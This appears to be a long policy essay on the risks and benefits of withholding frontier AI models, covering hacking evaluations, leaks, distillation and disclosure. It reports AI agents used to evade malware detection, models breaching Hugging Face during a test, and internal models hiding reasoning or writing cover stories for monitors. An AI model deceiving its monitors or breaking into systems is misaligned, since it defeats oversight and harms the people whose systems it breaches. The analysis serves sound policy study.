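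Mythos still had a lead. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with GPT-5.5's 3. That difference could well be luck, because two equally good models with success rates near 45% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Better evidence of a lead is that the newer Mythos completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before. Anthropic's exclusivity had therefore ended for one kind of attack and probably not for another, so any single figure for an exclusivity period needs to specify the capability it refers to.

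Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI cannot say whether either model could break into a well-defended company. GPT-5.5's customers were also subject to OpenAI's safeguards, so they may not have been able to use every capability AISI measured.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* named a large OpenAI model, code-named Spud, as the next to watch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already described it in public. AISI also wrote in April that other developers would probably build models with Mythos's abilities. A security team that followed the news could have expected another model to match Mythos soon, but could not have known the date. Sixteen days is about how long software makers took on average to patch a serious flaw, according to Anthropic.

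GPT-5.5 also helps to interpret the calm after Fable 5's release. GPT-5.5 had similar hacking skills and was released to the public in April, before Glasswing's partners had done most of their repairs, yet no surge of break-ins linked to it appears to have followed. This makes it less likely that the repairs explain the quiet summer, and more likely that safeguards worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

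### When a rival publishes the weights

Once a rival publishes its model's weights, nobody can block dangerous requests or ban users, so the lag of open-weight models is the better measure of when a dangerous ability gets beyond anyone's control.

Epoch AI has estimated this lag at about four months, and AISI at four to seven. Both estimates are based on test performance, and a model can match another's overall score without matching its most dangerous skill. They also compare models that people outside the companies can use, so for a withheld model, the time from first internal use to an open-weight equivalent would include the delay before release. If a company keeps a model internal for four months and open-weight developers match it four months after release, the total wait is eight months. The wait could be longer if the company never releases the model, since rivals would have nothing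 to copy.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes panic in Washington, although Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models. Officials accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude and ChatGPT, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

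A shortage of chips may slow such rivals more than a lack of ideas. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Under the formula above, a 12.5-fold shortfall means a wait of about two years for any fixed capability. But a White House official said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If so, an estimate based on China's own chip production would have overstated how long the public had to prepare.

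### Two surprises: ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

Supporters of early release can cite two occasions when a rival's model surprised people around the world. Secrecy contributed to the surprise each time, but price, design and publicity contributed more.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but let few outsiders use. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and kept it internal. Schools suddenly had to deal with machine-written homework. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May.

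If Google had opened LaMDA to everyone in 2021, teachers would probably have met the problem earlier and in a milder form, so withholding it probably made the surprise worse. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and the model behind ChatGPT was closely related to models already on sale. Most of the capability was public before people outside the field noticed it. ChatGPT was free, trained for conversation, and usable without programming skill. Many people quickly began using capability that was already available, and the shock came more from that sudden adoption than from what labs had withheld.

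Google's own reaction is hard to explain by withholding. Google declared a "code red", as the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* recalls, even though it had known for more than a year what such a system could do. It hadn't known how many people would want one, and even thorough internal testing would not have revealed that. This supports the idea that developers learn from release, but Google learned about demand, and the shock it suffered was commercial rather than related to safety.

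DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

Capabilities like R1's were already public, because OpenAI had offered customers a preview of o1 since September 2024, a little over four months before R1's release. R1 was surprising because DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of o1's price, published the weights, and built the model in China despite American restrictions on chip exports. Investors feared that companies would need fewer Nvidia chips than expected. OpenAI's secrecy played a smaller part in the surprise. The company had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, which may have led people to believe that its methods would be hard to copy.

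DeepSeek had also given warning by showing a preview of R1 in November and publishing the base model in December, along with the claim that the final training run had cost less than $6 million. This information was public, but most investors had no reason to look at it and took no notice until the app became popular.

Both cases suggest that releasing a model early may not keep the shock small. If few people pay the model's price or can use the tool it is offered through, the shock comes later, when someone makes the same capability cheap and easy to use.

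### Leaks and theft

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and within weeks hobbyists were running small versions on laptops.

The LLaMA leak shows how fast restricted access can fail when many recipients hold the weights themselves. It is much weaker evidence about the shock of a sudden jump in publicly available capabilities, because the public already had access to ChatGPT, which was more capable. The leak let people modify LLaMA and run it without Meta's permission, but it did not give them capabilities that were new to the public. No obvious wave of misuse followed. In July 2023 Meta chose to publish the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

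#### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Mythos leaked differently, and its leak did involve a hidden capability gap. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a small group gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. This was 42 days after Anthropic's staff started using it and 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the leak ended Anthropic's exclusivity before its rival did. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also benefited from information hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models.

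The group's members collect information about unreleased models in a private online channel. When Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, they had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. This wording suggests Anthropic may not have discovered the intrusion itself.

The damage was limited because the group had no copy of the model and could only use it on someone else's servers, so Anthropic could cut off access once it found the route. Anthropic was also lucky in who got in, because criminals would have had two weeks of access to Mythos while most of the world's defenders had no access to it.

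Restricted access adds people and systems that can fail. If each of 200 partner organisations has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is 18% a month. A company that widens access to help more defenders has to accept some of this risk or spend more on checking its partners.

#### Why a thief would want an unreleased model

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, explain why internal models are especially attractive to foreign governments. A country that steals a model after its public release is still months behind, so to reach the frontier it has to steal the newest internal model. Doing so saves a training cost that was approaching $1 billion and gets around export controls on chips. If the model can automate AI research, the thief can also use it to build the next one. A wider gap between internal and public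 models therefore makes theft more rewarding.

In 2025, AI developers' security was not yet strong enough to counter that incentive. The research organisation RAND divides such security into five levels, from one that deters amateur hackers to one that could withstand the most capable states. Google said Gemini 2.5 met the second-lowest level. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the AI company xAI's internal models. Neither incident is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights. Delaney and Acharya doubt that competition will fix the problem, because strict security is expensive and slows research, and a company that skimps on it may get ahead.

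METR points out that the risk of theft starts as soon as the weights exist. A company can end the risks of public use by taking a model offline, and the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But someone can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

An earlier public release would do little to prevent such a theft, since thieves could still steal the weights of a model that customers use through the company's servers. Earlier release would make the stolen copy less valuable, because other people would already have most of its abilities and some experience defending against them, but the thief would still have a version without safeguards. The risk of theft is a reason mainly for better security and only secondarily for earlier release.

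A government that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer may not notice it, and the public may not know that the model exists. Telling the public what the model can do, even without releasing it, would help defenders prepare for an attacker who had those abilities.

An unreleased model can also do harm outside the company without being leaked. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Withholding a model from customers does not protect against this kind of breach, and releasing the model would not have contained this one either.

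### EternalBlue: a withheld capability that did cause a shock

The clearest historical example comes from outside AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built an exploit, EternalBlue, that let an attacker take over other computers on a network. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained some of the NSA's tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. In June,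 attackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage.

Much of the overhang argument fits this case. The agency withheld a capability, the people at risk could not adapt to it, and it got out on a date the agency did not choose. Microsoft's customers had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry, but could have had five years. Many had not installed it by then, so a longer warning might not have protected everyone, but it would have left far fewer computers exposed.

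The best remedy was for the NSA to tell Microsoft privately about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Publishing the exploit in 2012 would have given it to criminals five years earlier, before any fix existed. EternalBlue is therefore a good argument for disclosing flaws to those who can fix them, but not a good one for giving everyone the dangerous tool. On this reading, a programme such as Glasswing is closer than a public release to what the NSA should have done.

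EternalBlue is an imperfect comparison for AI. A single fix stopped it, while a model that is good at hacking can find new flaws after software makers fix the old ones. Unlike a company's internal models, the exploit also did not grow stronger while it was secret. The case shows that a hidden capability can get out and do great harm, but not that the harm increases with the gap between hidden and public capabilities.

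### How long exclusivity lasts

A simple calculation brings the different routes together. Suppose that in each month there is a 15% chance that a rival matches the withheld model and a 3% chance that the model leaks, and that the two events are independent. These rates are invented. The chance that the model is still exclusive after t months is

chance of exclusivity = (0.85 × 0.97)^t

This gives 31% after six months and 10% after twelve. The odds fall below half during the fourth month.

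| Assumed monthly chances | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match 15%, leak 3% | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| Match 15%, no leaks | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| Match 28%, leak 3% | 34% | 12% | 1% |
| No rivals, leak 3% | 91% | 83% | 69% |

When rivals are close, even perfect security barely lengthens the exclusivity period, because a leak comes before a rival matches the model, or in the same month, in only about one case in six. Security has more effect on who gets the capability, which matters because a thief will not add the safeguards that a rival probably would before selling its model.

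The number of rivals makes a large difference. Four rivals with a 4% monthly chance each produce the 15% in the example, and eight produce the 28% in the third row. This arithmetic is behind the warning in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) that controlling which AI systems spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them.

The monthly chance of a match is probably not constant, because rivals are unlikely to match a new model in its first weeks and falling costs make a match more likely over time. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points each month, with the same 3% monthly risk of a leak, the developer has a 66% chance of keeping its exclusivity for three months, a 25% chance for six months, and less than a 1% chance for twelve months. Its head start would be fairly dependable at first, but it could not expect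 that lead to last long.

These figures support the third step of the argument but also limit the shock it predicts. When a rival matches a withheld model and releases its own, the public gets only the equivalent of that older model, while the developer's newer ones remain hidden. If rivals catch up within four months and task length doubles every four, those newer models can by then handle tasks about twice as long. After a year's exclusivity they could handle tasks eight times as long, but in the first example only one withheld model in ten stays exclusive that long.

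This reassurance depends on rivals releasing what they build. The public could see OpenAI end Anthropic's exclusivity because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale. If both companies kept their next models internal, as staff at each were discussing in November 2026, they could keep matching each other without anyone outside learning what the models can do. The gap between internal and public models could then keep growing until a third developer caught up, and if that developer published its weights, nobody could withdraw them.

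## What an earlier release costs

If a rival or a leak is likely to end a company's exclusivity within months, withholding a model gains the company only those months. The delay may still be worthwhile, because an earlier release gives attackers and competitors the model sooner, and the revenue may pay for a stronger successor. The case for earlier release depends on one large, late jump in available capability doing more harm than earlier access and a stronger successor would.

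### When defenders gain more than attackers

A public release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The danger that follows depends on how quickly each side can use it:

time at risk = time defenders need − time attackers need − defenders' head start

Suppose a software flaw takes two weeks to fix and attackers with the model can exploit it within hours. If the software's makers get no head start, users are at risk for about two weeks. If the makers can't find the flaw without the model, delaying the release without giving them access only postpones the danger. If the AI company gives them access two weeks early, they can have a fix ready before the release, though it protects only users who install it.

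Biological weapons are different because defences against a new pathogen could take years to build. Suppose they take five years, and governments can start as soon as they get a credible warning. Delaying a model's release by four months after the warning would then remove only four of the 60 months of risk. An ordinary release lag would therefore be far too short to make a model safe if it could help someone build such a weapon. The developer would have to keep that ability blocked for years after releasing the rest of the model.

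Defenders also gain more from early access when their repairs last. A browser maker that searches its own code thoroughly and updates every user automatically can leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit, because fixed flaws stay fixed. A vaccine, however, usually protects against only one pathogen and its close relatives, so an attacker can choose a different one.

AI Futures Notes agrees that biology probably favours attackers more than computer security does, but adds that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. Few people need help altering a deadly virus, but refusing to explain how break-ins work hurts defenders far more because security teams everywhere need that knowledge.

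### What hackers have done with public models

Releasing a frontier model earlier carried little risk in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing exploits for them.

By 2026 criminals and spies were using public models for whole operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. This automation removes much of the delay that a new detection rule used to cause attackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

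Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate's AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours.

Many of these break-ins relied on phishing and stolen credentials rather than undiscovered flaws. Patching does little against these methods, so lasting repairs give defenders an advantage against only part of computer crime. A head start like Project Glasswing's would not have stopped an attacker who already had a valid password.

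Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it had no comparison group of similar criminals working without Claude, so it could only judge, not measure, how much the models helped. All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Fable 5's classifiers may have prevented this, but Fable 5 had been continuously public for only two months by the end of August, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The cases are good evidence that releasing a moderately capable model helps attackers, but they can't show how much damage Mythos would have done without safeguards.

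Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, so it could at least see these operations, ban the accounts and share what it learned with authorities. A developer that publishes its model's weights would not have seen the operations.

### What is known about biological misuse

Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer rule this out for its current models, though that does not prove they are dangerous. Anthropic responded by adding stricter blocks, most notably to Fable 5.

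Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm, did research that could support biological weapons. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited this work to two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which mostly gave clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two toxin projects also went largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from designing new molecules.

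The remaining case shows how little a ban may achieve. A platform that served dozens of life scientists hid its users' location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. The platform also sent other companies' more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. If those models are good enough, one company's release adds little danger and its delay protects the public very little. The delay has real value only while the withheld model is clearly better than the alternatives.

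Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude. Writing a grant application is very different from growing and spreading a pathogen, and none of the cases includes a comparison between novices who have the model and novices who don't. But misjudging a biological ability could lead to a pandemic before anyone could build defences, so a developer can reasonably withhold one on much weaker evidence than it would need to withhold an ability to find software flaws.

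### How much competitors learn by copying

A released model also helps the developer's rivals, who can distil it by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

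By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and given minimum counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume the longer campaigns ran for all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
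| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Withholding a model seems to prevent this kind of copying. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was public. Safeguards on a public model can also help. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the classifiers spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

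The Chinese companies had a strong motive to distill American models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development and say it significantly shortens their timelines, but they give no figure for the time saved.

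#### Doubts about the size of the effect

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a rival learned from them. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mostly helps at an early stage of post-training, when developers train a model on about a million worked examples. The long reinforcement learning stage that follows accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. If Lambert is right, a company that withholds only its newest model may hardly slow its imitators. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the benefit is uneven and can be massive for an ability that a rival has no process for training. Rivals would therefore gain most from copying a withheld model that has an unusual new skill.

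The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how uncertain the evidence is. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train the model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. The dates support Lambert's view, since Fable 5 was public for three days in June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Anthropic also counts only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. If that case was Zhipu's failed attempt, Anthropic's count does not include a Moonshot campaign against Fable.

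The agencies' advisory has another problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so part of the list must be wrong unless the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

American and Chinese models converged, but *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, warns that this alone doesn't show that distillation was the cause. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. Most of the narrowing came before the distillation campaigns that Anthropic has disclosed, although earlier ones may have gone undetected. SCSP also stresses that providers' counts are allegations that nobody has independently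 verified.

Defenders of the accused companies see a commercial motive behind the charges. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the researcher Tian Feng, who calls the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to work for SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. American developers also have an interest, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that they face similar accusations about their own training data.

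Rivals can also use a released model in their research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. This help doesn't depend on copying, so Lambert's doubts don't apply to it. A developer could train the public version to refuse to help with frontier AI research, but the model would then have to distinguish a rival's code from that of millions of ordinary programmers.

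If rivals build models faster and release them, the public gets access to stronger models sooner, and the gap between withheld and public models narrows. But everyone then has less time to prepare for the models that follow, and the leading company has less time for safety work before its rivals catch up.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

A launch can show competitors, even those who never use the model, that the result is possible and that customers want it. This can persuade them to invest more and test less. OpenAI took this risk seriously in 2023, the same year it published its case for gradual deployment.

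Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong competition records how the launch's timing, publicity and sales method might affect what it called acceleration risk, the risk of a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce the risk. OpenAI published the direction of these effects but not their size, and described the method as experimental. It launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay, so the prediction about waiting was never tested.

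OpenAI also warned, presumably with ChatGPT in mind, that a quiet launch may not help much when a product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. Withholding a model has the same weakness if the developer announces what the model can do. Competitors as well as defenders could learn what was possible from Anthropic's long system card for Mythos. Only complete secrecy would have kept this from competitors, and it would have left most defenders without warning.

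The forecasters were considering a race that had barely begun. By 2026 the leading companies were already investing heavily, so one more launch probably changes their plans less than GPT-4 did. MiniMax's one-day switch shows that competitors now respond to a release almost immediately, but MiniMax was already racing.

### How a release can pay for the next hidden model

An earlier release may also reopen the gap it was meant to close:

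earlier release → more sales, users and investment → more chips and researchers → faster progress → a larger lead for the next unreleased model

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) attributes the rise in Anthropic's annual revenue rate to more than $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month, to coding and agentic tasks. An earlier release adds only the increase in sales to revenue, since customers would otherwise have kept paying for the previous model. If a new model raised sales by 10%, releasing it a month sooner would bring in about $540 million, minus the cost of running it.

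The earlier formula for the gap shows how strong the loop would have to be to cancel the effect of an earlier release. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the unreleased model can do tasks twice as long as the public one can. Cutting the lag to three months reduces the factor to 1.7. To bring it back to two, the extra revenue would have to shorten the doubling time to three months, which means speeding up research by a third. One additional month of sales is unlikely to do that, but revenue from several successive releases might, especially if investors treat each one as proof that the company can keep growing.

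Serving customers also takes chips and staff away from research, so an earlier release could slow the next model down. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is another reason to doubt that revenue from a release speeds up development quickly. Revenue could still have a slower effect, since the company needs it to sustain its existing rate of growth.

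Users supply data as well as money. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi gave developers a free trial of one of its models to collect their coding sessions, which it then ran through Claude to produce training material. It is unclear how much other companies gain from their users' data.

Outsiders would need monthly figures for revenue, research computing and model performance before and after several releases to measure the loop. Fable 5's 19-day suspension in June was a small natural experiment. If Anthropic cut its research spending or lost investment because of the suspension, release revenue affects development quickly. If only sales fell, the loop is slower or weaker. But the suspension was short and companies order chips far ahead, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effects of a six-month delay.

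### What a developer can take back

A developer can't recall published weights or add safeguards to the copies people already have. It can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this stops only future use. Attackers keep the malware they have written and the records they have stolen, and rivals can still train models on the answers they have saved. Anthropic thinks that a model trained this way is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. Its research found that such training, called distillation, can transfer dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If a rival then publishes its model's weights, nobody can recall them, even if the original developer has switched off its own model.

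This weakens but doesn't remove the case for learning by release, which depends on being able to stop when something goes wrong. A copy takes time to train and may be worse than the original, so switching off the hosted model early still limits the damage. But a developer that expects to rely on withdrawal needs to detect distillation within days, because it is too late once a rival's model appears.

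ARI notes that capability also spreads through published research, which no withdrawal can undo.

### Why AI Futures Notes still favours release

AI Futures Notes accepts that an earlier release probably means more misuse in the near term. It says the largest downside of release is plausibly faster AI research by other developers, because this brings powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leader's lead.

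The writer nevertheless guesses that release looks better given most people's beliefs and values, unless they care only about misuse over the next weeks or months. One reason is that if the worst misuse would involve weapons invented by future superintelligent AI, society's handling of that AI matters more than any particular defence built now. The other is the risk of a takeover that begins with internal use, which the public can help prevent only if it understands in time what the models can do.

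A rough calculation shows what this judgment requires. Let p be the chance of a takeover, a the fraction of that risk that public awareness removes, b the fraction that faster rivals add, and m the added chance of an equally bad catastrophe through misuse. Release reduces the total risk if

p × (a − b) > m

If p and a are both 10% and b is 5%, which are invented values, release is worthwhile if it adds less than half a percentage point to the risk of a misuse catastrophe. A model with Mythos's hacking skills could stay under that limit, since both Anthropic and the writer consider its catastrophic risk low. A model that added one percentage point to the chance of an engineered pandemic would exceed it. If faster rivals add as much takeover risk as awareness removes, this argument can't justify release even when the misuse risk is negligible.

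The post doesn't estimate a or b, and the answer depends on the difference between them. Its evidence that awareness would lead to effective action comes mostly from a fictional scenario. The evidence that an earlier release would speed up rivals is better, and it has grown since the post appeared in June, with Anthropic's reports of distillation and of rivals using Claude in their own research. But Lambert gives good reasons not to assume that the effect is large. The writer's confidence that the benefits outweigh this drawback is therefore hard to support, though the conclusion may still be right.

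Safeguards improve the balance by lowering b and m. Zhipu's retreat from Fable 5 is an encouraging sign that safeguards can do this while leaving most of a model available. But they also lower a, because people learn less about abilities they cannot try.

The writer also grants that delaying release might be a step towards slowing internal use or development itself, and asks people who support delay for that reason to say so openly. A delay that did slow internal use would fall under the exception in the post's subtitle, so the post's case against waiting would not apply to it.

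## Closing the gap without a public release

An early release with serious drawbacks might be worthwhile if people had no other way to prepare, but other measures can provide some of the same benefits. A public release lets people learn what the model can do, lets them use it, and brings the public's models closer to the company's own. Without one, the company can still disclose what the model can do, give some people restricted access, and slow development, which can stop the gap in capability from growing.

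### Telling people what a hidden model can do

Paul Christiano made the general case for disclosure in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. He encouraged the team to publish its tests of AI agents, the results, and descriptions of what the agents did well and badly, even though this might attract more investment in agents. His main reason was that developers and governments who underestimate AI systems are less likely to take precautions. He also thought faster progress on language-model agents was roughly neutral and perhaps good, because such agents work in written steps that people can follow, and improving them early leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

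The point about written steps no longer holds up well. Mills's sources describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Speeding up rivals, or disclosing anything that helps them, is therefore riskier than it looked in 2023. But governments need to know what a model can do at least as much when its developer has trouble monitoring it.

How well outsiders can prepare depends on what a company discloses. OpenAI's perplexity scores are among the vaguer disclosures. The company expects further abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't know which ones. A hospital can't use this information, but a regulator could at least require new tests for dangerous abilities once a company's model reaches 0.70 and before its staff use the model widely.

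On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians could see which problems the model had solved and adjust their plans, and journals could prepare for many more submissions. One specialist who spent two weeks checking each manuscript would need almost 28 years to check all 722, so mathematics needs more formal proofs or more reviewers to absorb such results.

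OpenAI also shared some of the model's benefit by publishing the results, since anyone can build on a theorem without access to the system that proved it. But successes alone are a poor guide to a model's reliability. Readers would also need to know how many problems it failed to solve and how much computing it used. Mathematicians could use the results to prepare for better mathematics, but a bank's security team could only guess whether the same model was also better at breaking into computers.

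The Mythos system card was more useful to that security team because it named a dangerous ability and the kinds of software at risk. A bank that read it could schedule fixes sooner, but still couldn't use Mythos to search its own code.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders a different kind of warning, about the pace of progress. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, a ministry that had allowed two years to prepare for some future capability has only one. At the low and high ends of METR's range for the speedup, it would have about 18 months and 8 months, respectively.

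The assessment is much less useful for deciding what to prepare for. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Readers also saw only part of METR's case. According to thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

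Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside researchers cannot check it. This matters because METR's failure to find a bottleneck is one of the main reasons to expect progress to keep accelerating. According to KSL, the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" that would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

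METR did not endorse this reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's staff did not all agree with the main conclusion, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which of them was right.

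Anthropic's reason is a good one for hiding research methods, but it applies less well to information about what models can do. OpenAI faced the same problem 17 days later and chose to publish its perplexity scores. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI published how good its models had become, while Anthropic withheld how it was improving its own models so quickly. People who need to prepare mostly want to know what models can do, while rivals gain more from learning how to improve them.

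An earlier exercise suggests that evaluators can sometimes have deep access and still publish nearly everything that matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Apart from those METR noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. The exercise concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' intentions, and evidence about such behaviour probably helps rivals less than evidence about faster research.

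#### When companies report on themselves

Without outside evaluators, the public would have to trust the companies' own reports. METR has found serious problems with two of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

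The public version of Anthropic's August report was less candid than the private one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Officials who read only the public version could have thought that a doubling was still some way off.

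The correction also came late. METR reviewed the models Anthropic had on 15 July and published its review on 5 November. If task length doubles every four months, Anthropic's newest models could by then handle tasks nearly twice as long. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, any oversight has to happen before disclosure.

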